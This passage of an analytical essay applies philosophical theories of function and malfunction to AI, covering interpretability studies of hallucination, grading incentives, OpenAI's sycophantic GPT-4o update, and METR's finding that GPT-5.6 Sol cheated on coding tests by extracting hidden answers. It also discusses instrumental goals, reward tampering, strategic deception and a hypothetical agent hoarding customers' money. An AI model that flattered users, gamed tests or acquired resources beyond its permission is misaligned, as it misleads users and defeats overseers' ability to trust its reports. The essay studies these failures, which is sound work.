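Several philosophers argue that training can supply the missing standard. The conference paper cites Butlin, Coelho Mollo and Millière, and Goldstein and Levinstein as examples. They are mainly interested in whether a pattern of activity inside a network can represent something in the world. They draw on teleosemantics, a theory that explains what an internal state represents in terms of what it has the function of carrying information about.

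In the usual example, a certain kind of brain activity helped ancestral frogs survive and breed because it carried information about flies. The same activity in a living frog then has the function of carrying information about flies, and so it represents flies. If a thrown pellet triggers this activity, the frog's brain misrepresents the pellet as a fly.

For the unit in the smoke alarm, the history might go like this:

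1. At the start of training the weights are more or less random, and one unit happens to respond slightly to rising readings.
2. This makes the network a little better at telling smoke from steam, so the training procedure changes the weights in a way that strengthens the response.
3. After many rounds, the unit responds strongly to fast climbs, and other units have come to depend on it.
4. The finished unit responds as it does partly because responding that way improved the score. Detecting fast climbs is therefore its function.

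Training isn't quite selection in the biological sense, because natural selection works on a population of variants, while training changes a single network and the alternative versions never exist. The unit also doesn't descend from earlier units the way an alarm descends from earlier alarms. But etiological theorists such as Justin Garson and Nicholas Shea use a wider notion, under which a function can also come from a process that stabilises a trait, such as learning from feedback, and training fits that description well.

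This answer keeps the etiological theory's advantages in explaining by-products and failures. For example, the unit may also respond to the hum of a refrigerator, but that isn't its function if responding to the hum never improved the score.

Its drawback is that the relevant evidence is hard to get. The finished weights show what a unit does now but not why training kept it. To find out, the engineers would need copies of the network saved at different points in training. They could disable the unit in each copy and see whether the score got worse.

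### Deployment functions

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes to derive the functions of a network's parts from what people want from the whole. It does so with two definitions:

- An AI system has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X.
- A component has the deployment function of doing F if, by doing F, it contributes to the system's deployment function.

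The manufacturer sells its network for telling smoke from steam. The unit contributes to that by responding to fast climbs, so that is the unit's function, regardless of whether anybody looks inside the network or how the unit came about.

The paper's reply to Hurshman uses the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually long in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but they wanted concrete that would withstand the sea, and the minerals helped to provide it. On this account, forming the plates was therefore the minerals' function. The Romans' intentions determined that function indirectly, without anyone having a belief about the minerals.

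The example shows that a part can have a function even if people are unaware of it. It is less useful against the etiological theory. Romans presumably kept using the recipe because harbour walls made with it lasted, so the minerals in later walls were there partly because of what the plates had done in earlier ones. The two theories differ only about the first wall, where the deployment account ascribes a function at once and a theory based on copying ascribes none until the recipe has been reused.

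The paper sets three requirements for a theory of functions in AI systems. The first is normativity, which means the theory must provide a standard for when a component is malfunctioning. The deployment account bases this standard on what people expect of the whole system. Since people expect the alarm to tell smoke from steam, a component that doesn't make its "characteristic contribution" to this is malfunctioning.

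The definition itself doesn't guarantee that result. Suppose a damaged memory chip changes a weight and the unit stops activating. It now contributes nothing, so under a literal reading of the definition it has no function that it could fail to perform. Cummins's account had the same problem with the dead sensor. The word "characteristic" solves the problem if it refers to what the unit usually does, or to what it does in other copies of the network. The standard then depends partly on past performance, though in use rather than in training.

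The second requirement is that a theory allow for misrepresentation. If a component's function is to carry information that smoke is present, but steam activates it, the component misrepresents the steam as smoke. Etiological theories also meet both requirements, as the paper acknowledges.

Its case against them therefore depends on the third requirement, explanatory relevance. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained models, want to predict failures, correct bad behaviour and build models that serve people better. The paper argues that these concerns are largely ahistorical. The researchers want to know how a component contributes to the tasks people use the model for today, which may differ from what training rewarded.

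The paper describes interpretability research as mostly ignoring history. That is fair for diagnosis, because an engineer can find the silent unit without knowing how it developed. But preventing a fault in the next model requires asking how training produced it, and interpretability researchers do ask such questions. For example, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a model first learns about many separate kinds of harm from general text, and that later training connects them into a general response to harmful requests.

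### A word predictor that answers questions

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text, which produces a base model. Fine-tuning then trains the base model to respond like a helpful assistant. The etiological and deployment accounts differ most clearly about a part's function when people use a model for a task other than the one that shaped its parts.

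Lindsey and colleagues prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024, with the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of". They left out the conversation format that normally makes the model respond as an assistant. It continued with "Pickleball" and a description of the game. The model had no information about anyone called Michael Batkin, but in ordinary text a sentence that begins like this is likely to continue with a sport.

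Some part of the network must have raised the probability of sports at that point. If pre-training kept this part because it improved predictions, then on the etiological account its function is to favour likely continuations, and it performed that function when the model produced "Pickleball". Suppose a firm then deploys the same model to answer factual questions. On the deployment account, the part's function is to supply the sport a person actually plays, because that is how it would help answer such questions, and it failed to do so in Batkin's case.

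Under the etiological verdict, the firm is at fault for using a word predictor as a reference book. This verdict is more useful for explaining why the model behaves as it does. The deployment verdict is more useful to a customer who has received a wrong answer, but it depends on letting any use confer a function. If somebody uses a smoke alarm as a paperweight, its sensor contributes some weight, so by the same definitions the sensor has the function of being heavy. The definitions therefore fail Houkes and Vermaas's first requirement for a theory, that it distinguish proper from accidental functions. A defender could add this distinction, perhaps by counting only uses that the developer or deployer has recommended.

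Fine-tuning reduces the difference between the two accounts, because it is also a kind of training and developers use it to discourage invented answers. When the researchers asked about Batkin's sport in the normal conversation format, the model produced an apology and a statement that it could find no definitive record of him.

### Familiar names and refusals

To find out how the model produces that apology, Lindsey and colleagues first had to decide what to count as a part. Single neurons are poor candidates because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. The researchers look instead for "features", patterns that often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or a rhyme. They admit that the notion is still fuzzy. Their method has four steps:

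1. They train a more readable model to imitate the original. In place of the original's neurons it has 30 million features, of which only a few are active at a time.
2. For one prompt, they trace which features influenced which others, and through them the output. They add correction terms where the imitation departs from the original, and they copy the original's attention patterns, which govern how information moves between words.
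3. They remove the minor connections, then group related features by hand and label the groups.
4. They go back to the original model, strengthen or weaken a group of features, and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

The tracing suggested that refusal is the default. In the conversation format, a group of "can't answer" features is active unless something suppresses it. A name also activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the refusal. If the name is familiar, "known entity" and "known answer" features become active and suppress both other groups, and the model answers.

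The researchers then intervened on these features in several prompts.

| Question | Intervention | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | None | An apology |
| | Strengthen the "known answer" and "known entity" features | A seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | None | "Basketball" |
| | Weaken the "known answer" features | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" |
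| | Strengthen the "unknown name" features | Still no refusal |
| Name a paper by Josh Batson | None | An apology |
| | Strengthen the "known answer" features | An invented answer |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | None | A well-known paper that he didn't write |
| | Weaken the "known answer" and "known entity" features a good deal | Eventually a refusal |

Batson is one of the study's authors, and his name seems not to have been familiar to the model. Karpathy is a much better-known AI researcher, and his name activated several of the same features as Jordan's, though less strongly. These features suppressed the refusal even though the model couldn't correctly name one of his papers.

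Most of the interventions came out as predicted, but they had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have interesting effects. For this reason, and because they failed to produce a refusal about Jordan, the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they publish are successes. So the study gives good evidence that this mechanism operates in these examples, but much weaker evidence about how many invented answers it explains.

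A few months earlier, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) had reported supporting evidence from other models, two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and one of Meta's Llama 3.1. The researchers asked the Gemma models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, another technique for breaking a network's activity down into features, to look for features active almost only for known items or almost only for unknown ones.

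They found both. In the smaller Gemma model, the feature for unknown items responded to the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the film title *20 Angry Men*. When the researchers strengthened it, the chat version of the model refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown items. When they altered the weights so that the network could no longer produce that pattern, it refused much less often. The larger Gemma model and Llama showed similar but weaker effects.

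The two studies disagree in one respect. Ferrando and colleagues could make the model refuse to answer a question about a famous basketball player by strengthening the feature for unknown items, while the corresponding change in Claude did not produce a refusal about Jordan. The disagreement may not mean much, because the models and techniques differ and Ferrando and colleagues used very strong interventions. But it is a reason not to assume that all language models handle unfamiliar names in the same way.

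### What would make it a misfire

Lindsey and colleagues write that these circuits "are designed to prevent the model from hallucinating" (making things up), although nobody designed them in the ordinary sense. Anthropic's article says that the suppression of a refusal in cases like Karpathy's happens "incorrectly" and calls it a "misfire". An engine misfires when the fuel in a cylinder fails to ignite as it should, so the word implies that the features were supposed to do something else.

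If functions require beliefs about the component, nobody had grounds to say these features had functions when the model came out, because nobody knew the features existed. People could still have said that the model failed by its developers' standard, since they had trained it to admit ignorance and it invented an answer. On this view, the features caused the failure but did not themselves malfunction, just as a working electrical switch can cause a gas explosion.

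The causal-role theory does not justify the word either. The features suppress the refusal for both Jordan and Karpathy, and they play this role equally well whether the answer is true or false. The same account of the network explains both results.

On the etiological account, the word is right if training kept the suppression because it let through correct answers. Ferrando and colleagues found their features in the base model, before any fine-tuning for refusals, and concluded that fine-tuning had probably repurposed an existing mechanism. The features also affect how the network looks up facts. Strengthening the feature for unknown items makes the later parts of the network that normally extract facts about a name attend less to that name. Pre-training may therefore have kept name recognition because it helped manage recall, and fine-tuning may have connected it to refusals later.

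If the features' function is to manage recall, they worked correctly in Karpathy's case. The model does have information about him, since the paper it named is a sensible guess for somebody who works on deep learning. If their function comes from the later connection, which Capraru's idea of giving more weight to recent causes would favour, whether they malfunctioned depends on how the developers scored answers during fine-tuning. If the developers rewarded answers about familiar people only when those were true, the features malfunctioned by letting a false one through. But if confident guesses about familiar people also tended to score well, the features did what training had kept them for.

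The deployment account seems to give a quicker answer. People use the chatbot to get facts, and suppressing refusals helps only when the model can supply them. In Karpathy's case it couldn't, so the suppression would be a misfire. However, the same suppression helps a novelist who wants titles of imaginary papers, so the same event would be a misfire in one conversation and not in another. A defender of the account can accept this, since a heat exchanger's function may also vary with its use, heating in one plant and cooling in another.

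A harder problem for both accounts is saying exactly what the features are supposed to detect. The researchers' labels, "known entity" and "known answer", suggest different jobs. The features were right about Karpathy if their job is to detect familiar names, but wrong if it is to detect questions that the model can answer correctly. For most famous people, the model both recognises the name and can answer questions correctly, so doing either job would have improved the score in training and would be useful in a chatbot. Teleosemantics has long had the same difficulty with the frog, whose brain activity might be about flies or about any small dark thing that moves. Anthropic's explanation, that the model recognises a name without knowing anything else about the person, doesn't settle which job the features have. It also doesn't quite fit Karpathy, because the model knew enough about him to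 make a plausible guess.

The choice affects how one describes the fault and where one tries to repair it. If the features are poor detectors of what the model can answer, developers should make them more accurate. If they are good detectors of familiar names, every component performed its function, and the fault is that familiarity alone can suppress a refusal. The second case resembles the inventor's first alarm, in which every part worked but the sensor was at the wrong angle. Floridi and colleagues would call the fault a design error because every copy of the model shares it, although the error is in something no designer drew up.

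Some evidence suggests that a network can carry a separate signal about whether its answer will be right. In a small Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature whose activity just before an answer differed between correct and incorrect answers. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, this difference could be used to tell which was which about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The feature also responds to text about things nobody has disclosed or established, such as a news report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. It is too unreliable to be the only basis for a chatbot's refusals, but closer to what a user needs than a feature that responds to a famous name.

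## When a system meets its specification and defeats its purpose

Whether the "known answer" features misfired over Karpathy's paper depends partly on how the developers scored the model's answers during training. The score largely serves as a trained network's specification, because the developers don't write down what the network must do in each situation. When a network scores very well but serves its users badly, it is hard to say exactly what it has failed to do.

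### What a score leaves out

The engineers who want a smoke alarm that ignores steam can recognise a dangerous fire when they see one, but they can't write a rule that detects one from light-sensor readings, so they train a network instead. They label 1,000 recordings and score the network by the share it classifies correctly. Steam is easier to record than fire, so only 50 of the recordings contain smoke. A network that never sounds the alarm scores 95%, which is higher than the 92% scored by a network that detects all 50 fires but also sounds in 80 of the steamy bathrooms.

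Engineers would notice an alarm that stayed silent and change the score, perhaps by counting a missed fire as heavily as 20 false alarms. But they would then have to put a number on something they knew only by judgement, and other gaps between the score and the purpose are harder to notice. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) reports a classification of such gaps by Pan and colleagues. A score can give the right things the wrong weight, as with the missed fires. It can measure a different property that usually accompanies the wanted one, such as how fast the sensor's reading climbs instead of how dangerous the fire is. Or it can measure the right thing over too narrow a range, such as only in kitchens.

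Training tends to widen these gaps. At the start the network performs badly, so almost any change that raises its score also makes it a better alarm. Once the easy improvements have run out, some of the remaining ways to raise the score depend on quirks of the recordings, and training reinforces these as readily as real improvements. If the engineers then train twenty networks and keep the one with the highest score, they again favour reliance on those quirks. The alarm may still be getting better in actual houses, but the score increasingly overstates how good it is.

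### Why guessing always pays

Lindsey and colleagues looked for the source of invented answers inside a model, but one can also look at how models are scored. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

They argue that pre-training makes such errors likely even if the training text contains no errors at all. Suppose someone has to judge whether statements are valid, when half are valid ones from the training text and half are random errors. Any base model can do this job, if one accepts the statements to which it gives a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

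error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's own output that is wrong. V is the set of valid statements, E is the set of plausible errors, and δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, which pre-training normally keeps small. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is small too. If a birthday never appears in the training text, the model can't work it out from the rest of the text, and it will misjudge close to half of the claims about such birthdays. Nearly all the birthdays it produces for these people will be wrong. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues also show that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

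A model that never makes an error is easy to build, because it can reply "I don't know" to every question. Such a model would be useless, as would an alarm that never raises a false alarm because its sensor is dead.

Models still give some invented answers after fine-tuning, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way people grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a chance *p* of being right, guessing scores *p* on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing therefore raises the expected score however small *p* is, as in an exam without negative marking.

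Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence level between 0 and 1. A guess then scores *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) on average, which is above 0 only if *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 here by mistake.) A model with a 0.6 chance of being right would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average by answering, so it would score higher by responding "I don't know". The table repeats the calculation for other values of *t*.

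| *t* | Cost of an error | Average score of a guess with *p* = 0.6 | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Guess |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Guess |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | "I don't know" |

Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up in *Nature*, tested this on 4,326 factual questions. The researchers used a simple precaution in which a model answers twice, then declines to answer if it judges that its two answers disagree. For xAI's Grok 4, the precaution lowered the share of right answers from 49% to 36%, but it raised the average score from 0.02 to 0.21 when the researchers deducted a point for each error. The other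 three models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, showed the same pattern. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have rejected a change that made all four models more trustworthy. The researchers also told the models the penalty for an error. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the precaution, so they would have done better by never answering.

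This is good evidence that choosing models by accuracy discourages caution. It is weaker evidence that the tests are why models still invent answers, because the experiment changed the models' instructions but not their training.

A developer who wants to penalise errors still has to decide by how much. According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's guidance only ranks a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. A penalty of 0.1 and a penalty of 9 both respect that ranking. If a guess has a 0.6 chance of being right, answering is worth 0.56 points on average under the first penalty and −3 under the second. So the ranking doesn't determine whether the model should have answered.

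How heavily an error should be penalized depends on the context of use. Kalai and colleagues observe that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of a lift. They propose stating the penalty in each test question, which makes the test fair, but they admit that chatbot users rarely say how sure they want an answer to be. In those cases, somebody still has to judge how much harm a wrong answer could do.

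### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such models partly by scoring their responses with several reward signals and making highly scored responses more likely. The signals reflect whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules, and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes, including better use of feedback and memory and more recent data, and it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they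 weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The users' ratings probably made the problem worse, according to the same assessment, because people sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them.

Before the launch, the model did well in most of OpenAI's prepared tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. The company also gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had talked to it said its behaviour felt slightly off. But no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because the users had responded well. The roll-out began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

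Whether the update met its specification depends on what counts as the specification. OpenAI's written specification, the Model Spec, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the model clearly had different goals from the ones OpenAI wanted. The update broke the written rules but passed the tests that were meant to stand in for them. The trial with users couldn't catch the fault because it relied on the same sort of approval as the new reward signal. Ariane 5's reserve unit had a similar problem, since it ran the same software as the unit it was there to replace.

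A thumbs-up shows that somebody liked a response at that moment. Someone who asks whether to send an angry resignation letter may enjoy a reply that encourages him, then regret sending it a week later. In de Jong and De Haro's terms, developers can learn something about the direct aim from these ratings, but very little about the ultimate aim.

The cause is less certain than the sequence of events. OpenAI wrote only that the changes "may have played a part", and Fortune reported a hacker's claim that the model's hidden instructions had also changed. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that qualities such as supportiveness can have unintended side effects, and that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. OpenAI has since promised to block a launch based on its testers' impressions, even when the metrics look good. The promise is sensible, and it implies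 that the company can recognise some failures before it can measure them.

### One model and three measurements

METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do, met the same difficulty when it tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR reports a model's "50% time horizon". A model with a horizon of eight hours completes half of the tasks that would take a person eight hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

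METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code detailing the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. The evaluation's result depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

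| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

Suppose, for example, that a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on five and gets stuck on three. Its success rate is 20% (two out of ten) if METR counts cheating as failure, 40% (two out of five) if METR excludes the five cheating attempts, and 70% (seven out of ten) if METR counts cheating as success. Tasks of this length are within the model's 50% horizon only if cheating counts as success.

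Some of the spread is ordinary statistical uncertainty. The first two intervals overlap between 13 and 40 hours, and the second is very wide because discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. But the highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest, entirely because METR classified the same attempts differently.

Each treatment suits a different question. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the work it was asked to do. A firm that wants a working program needs that figure, since a program that copies the expected answers will be useless on new data. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model can pass by any means, which matters to someone worried about what it could break into. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating would estimate what the model can do when it doesn't cheat, but only if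 it cheats equally often on easy and hard tasks. If it cheats mostly where it would otherwise get stuck, the estimate will be too high.

METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from other test results from OpenAI, and from the long-term trend, that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

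The definition of cheating also depends on a statement of what the task forbids, and METR thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Extracting the expected answer is clearly not what the testers wanted, but this would be harder to prove if the instructions said only "make the tests pass."

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see. If later models showed much less of it, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. A low rate of detected cheating is also only a proxy for honest work, and developers who train models to lower that rate could widen the gap between detected and actual cheating.

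### An earlier list of failures

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) classify the ways AI fails, focusing mostly on products that don't work at all. They complain that scholars and policymakers worry about the ethics of AI systems while assuming that the systems work.

"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" explains why it is hard to define what "working" means. Fitness for the intended use is a poor definition because some intended uses are impossible. If working means living up to the vendor's claims, the vendor can choose a specification that doesn't solve the buyer's problem. If it means meeting the expectations of everyone affected, nearly every ethical complaint counts as a failure to work. The paper instead classifies 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself failed, drawn from a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies.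 It sorts them into four groups with ten kinds of failure.

| Group | Kinds | An example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impossible tasks | Impossible in concept; impossible in practice | Researchers claimed to predict from a person's face whether he or she was a criminal |
| Engineering failures | Bad design; bad implementation; missing safety features | Idaho set limits on disability assistance with a formula whose makers had thrown out two-thirds of their records as faulty |
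| Failures after deployment | Lack of robustness; adversarial attack; unanticipated interactions | Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of a year's face searches |
| Communication failures | False or overstated claims; misrepresented capabilities | A start-up sold "AI" bookkeeping that dozens of human accountants did by hand |

Nest Labs made a smoke and carbon monoxide detector that people could switch off by waving at it. In testing, the company found that somebody could do this by accident, so a feature meant for convenience could defeat the purpose of the whole device. The detector was recalled in 2014. Raji and colleagues class this as a missing safety feature, since no device can recognise a wave with complete accuracy and this one had nothing to prevent an accidental shutdown.

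The list is still a good guide to products that don't work, but it has no separate entry for a system that becomes good at the wrong thing. The flattering update would probably count as bad design. Cheating on a test is harder to place. It resembles an adversarial attack with the roles reversed, because the system's output misleads the people checking it. Alarm makers have never needed a category for this, because alarms don't detect when they are about to be inspected.

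Research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, supplies some of the missing entries, and Fourie collects several of them. In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for a goal other than the one its developers trained it for. In reward tampering, it interferes with its own score or the information used to calculate it. In strategic deception, it misleads people to reach its goal. Researchers had described some of these possibilities before 2022, and evaluations such as METR's have since added detailed examples.

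The GPT-4o update is evidence against Raji and colleagues' view that it is premature to worry about badly chosen objectives. They argued that the worry assumes developers can get a system to carry out any objective they state clearly. One of their own cases also counts against their view. A British investigation into cheating in English exams used voice recognition that marked 97% of the tests as suspicious, and the government cancelled visas based on such results. Raji and colleagues suspect, though they can't be sure, that the system's makers put far more weight on catching cheats than on protecting honest students. If so, a badly weighted objective did a great deal of harm even though the system was not very capable.

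### Are instrumental goals malfunctions?

Some writers on AI safety expect capable systems to acquire "instrumental goals", such as getting more resources, gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Nobody would have to ask for these, since they are useful for almost any other goal. Researchers usually discuss them as failures to prevent. Fourie argues that this is the wrong category, and bases the argument on Aristotle:

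1. An AI system is an artifact, so its ends come from outside, through training, deployment and use. Different people may impose different ends on it.
2. Once somebody has fixed an end, certain things become necessary for reaching it. A bed has to be stable and roughly level because it is for sleeping on, although nothing in the nature of wood requires this. Aristotle calls it hypothetical necessity.
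3. If developers reward long-term planning, and somebody deploys the system where resources are scarce, getting more resources can become necessary in the same way, although nobody specified it.
4. Such behaviour is therefore a structural feature of the system. "This is not a malfunction", Fourie writes, and developers can't remove it as they would remove a bug.

Fourie adds that similar behaviour can arise by accident, when training, a user's request and the surroundings combine in a way nobody foresaw. Aristotle's example of such an accident is a man who goes to the market to buy vegetables and happens to meet somebody who owes him money. Whether or not the behaviour is accidental, Fourie recommends managing it, for instance by limiting how far ahead a system plans, and says explicitly that managing it doesn't mean accepting harm.

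The third step needs a qualification. A bed needs a fairly level surface, but an agent can often finish its task without extra money or computers, which only improve its chances. What is necessary also depends on how the end is stated. If the end is to finish a job within a budget of £100, taking another £100 is not a means to it. Similarly, extracting the hidden answer helped GPT-5.6 Sol only if the end was to pass the tests rather than to write a working program.

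The fourth step is less convincing. If an inventor builds a smoke alarm with its sensor at the wrong angle, the alarm stays silent in smoke because of its structure, but Baker would still say that it malfunctions through bad design. Fourie correctly grants elsewhere that an artifact can "malfunction relative to intention while still operating according to its actual structure", so explaining a behaviour by a system's structure can't show that nothing has gone wrong.

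It also doesn't settle what users are owed. Suppose a bank offers its customers an AI agent that pays their bills, and promises that the agent will move money only on their instructions. The agent starts setting aside small sums so that it can always complete the next payment. On Franssen's view, the bank's promise gives the customers a right to something better, even if an engineer proves that the behaviour followed from the goal the bank had set. The proof might even make the bank's position worse, because the bank could have predicted a tendency that follows from the structure.

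Fourie's argument works better as advice about remedies. Smoke alarm makers cannot stop batteries from running down, so they add a warning chirp, and a maker who left it out would be selling a poor alarm. Similarly, correcting an agent each time it hoards money will achieve little while its training and surroundings still make hoarding useful.

Judged against similar artifacts, the comparison Floridi and colleagues use, GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating looks avoidable, because METR had detected less cheating in the other public models. A developer could answer that those models cheated less only because they were less able to, and METR's figures don't rule that out.

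## What general-purpose AI is for, and who decides

METR could call some of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts cheating because each task came with instructions. Someone using a general chatbot has much less to judge it by. Its maker offers it for writing, coding, translation, advice and conversation, usually with a warning that it makes mistakes. If it gives bad legal advice, it is hard to tell whether the chatbot has failed or the user has asked for something outside its purpose.

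In *Leveraging teleological explanation to support general-purpose AI assessment*, Fumagalli and Ferrario (2025) remark that calling an AI system "general purpose" sometimes just means that its purpose is unclear. They think teleological explanation can help, because saying what an artifact is for also provides a standard for judging it.

### Why a chair is easier to judge than a chatbot

Fumagalli and Ferrario use a chair to illustrate the difficulty. A chair that won't hold a door shut may still be a good chair. People would complain to the shop if it wobbled when they sat on it, but not if it failed to hold the door. It is much less obvious whether a search engine works badly when it puts sponsored links first, or whether criticising a language model's reasoning is like criticising the chair for not holding the door.

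One could judge such a system by whatever each person uses it for. The search engine might then be poor at informing people and excellent at showing them advertisements. Fumagalli and Ferrario object that if every use has its own standard, no use is correct or incorrect, and the system can never be shown to be at fault. This is slightly overstated, since a translation can be wrong even if translating is only one of a thousand uses. But it becomes hard to say the maker owed anyone a correct translation.

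Another option is to test what a general system can do, regardless of its purpose. *AI Evaluation* (2014), which predates today's chatbots, recommended testing specialised systems by task and general systems by ability. Similarly, customers can hold an electricity supplier to a voltage even though the supplier doesn't know what they will plug in.

Tests of ability are useful, but they miss some faults. For example, an OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users did well on tests of mathematics and coding. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting AI evaluations, uses fitness for purpose as its default objective, which means that the system performs its intended task adequately. If a system has no intended task, someone has to specify one to apply this objective.

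### Functions that makers and users agree on

Fumagalli and Ferrario adapt two conditions from Artiga for ordinary artifacts. Doing F is a proper function of an object if the object does F effectively when some people use it, and if its designer made it as one of a type that people reproduce because its members do F. Chairs meet both conditions for sitting.

General-purpose AI doesn't fit the second condition well. Chatbots and search engines both find information, and one neural network can classify texts or forecast a series of numbers. Fumagalli and Ferrario therefore suggest replacing the type with an agreement between designers and users. A function is proper if the designers provided for it and users use the system for it. If a developer offers a model for translation and somebody uses it to translate, a bad translation is a failure of the model. Functions that designers provided but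 nobody uses are improper, and so are uses that no designer provided for. Either side can later change which functions are proper, for instance when a developer adopts or forbids a use that customers discovered.

The requirement of actual use is a problem for new products. A translation feature that nobody has tried would have no proper function on the day of its release, although it might already be broken. Houkes and Vermaas avoid this problem because they require only that designers communicate a use plan. Fumagalli and Ferrario could similarly count a function as agreed once the maker has offered it and a customer has accepted.

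People outside the agreement present a harder problem. Suppose a software firm and an employer agree that a program is for cutting a thousand job applications down to twenty. The program does this in a minute, and both are satisfied. The applicants neither made the program nor use it, so the agreement leaves out their interest in a fair reading.

### Producer, product, consumer and purpose

The proposal builds on a scheme for information systems, such as search engines and social networks, from *A Teleological Approach to Information Systems Design* (Fumagalli, Ferrario and Guizzardi, 2024). The scheme relates the producer, the product, the consumer, and the purpose for which the producer designs the product or the consumer uses it.

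The scheme comes from teleosemantics, which Fumagalli and colleagues illustrate with honeybees instead of frogs. When a bee finds nectar, it performs a dance that shows other bees the direction and distance. The dance has done its job if the others find nectar there. Among bees, a given dance always indicates the same place. People can interpret a button or a menu in ways its designer never expected, so Fumagalli and colleagues describe design as a cycle:

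1. The producer makes a system with certain functions, for certain purposes.
2. The consumer uses some of its functions, perhaps for other purposes.
3. Both assess whether the use was successful.
4. The producer makes some functions easier to use or restricts others, and the consumer decides whether to go on using the system.

They also propose two measures. Let P be the set of functions that the producer designed and C the set that consumers use. Then

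transparency = |P ∩ C| / |P|

control = |P ∩ C| / |C|

Transparency is the share of designed functions that people use. Low transparency may mean the system does things its users don't know about, such as building profiles of them for advertisers. Control is the share of actual uses that the producer designed for.

Suppose a bank designs a chatbot to explain charges, report balances, block lost cards and recommend loans. Customers use it for the first three, but also for tax advice, letters of complaint and their children's homework. They use three of the four functions the bank designed, so transparency is 0.75, and the bank designed for three of their six uses, so control is 0.5. Fumagalli and colleagues suggest combining the two with a harmonic mean, which here gives 0.6.

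They also sketch a version in which the producer ranks its functions by importance. If people use three of six functions, the plain transparency score is 0.5. If those three are first, fourth and fifth on the producer's list, the ranked score is the average of 1/1, 2/4 and 3/5, which is 0.7. But if people use only the first three functions, the ranked score is 1, so a firm could put data collection at the bottom of its list and appear fully transparent.

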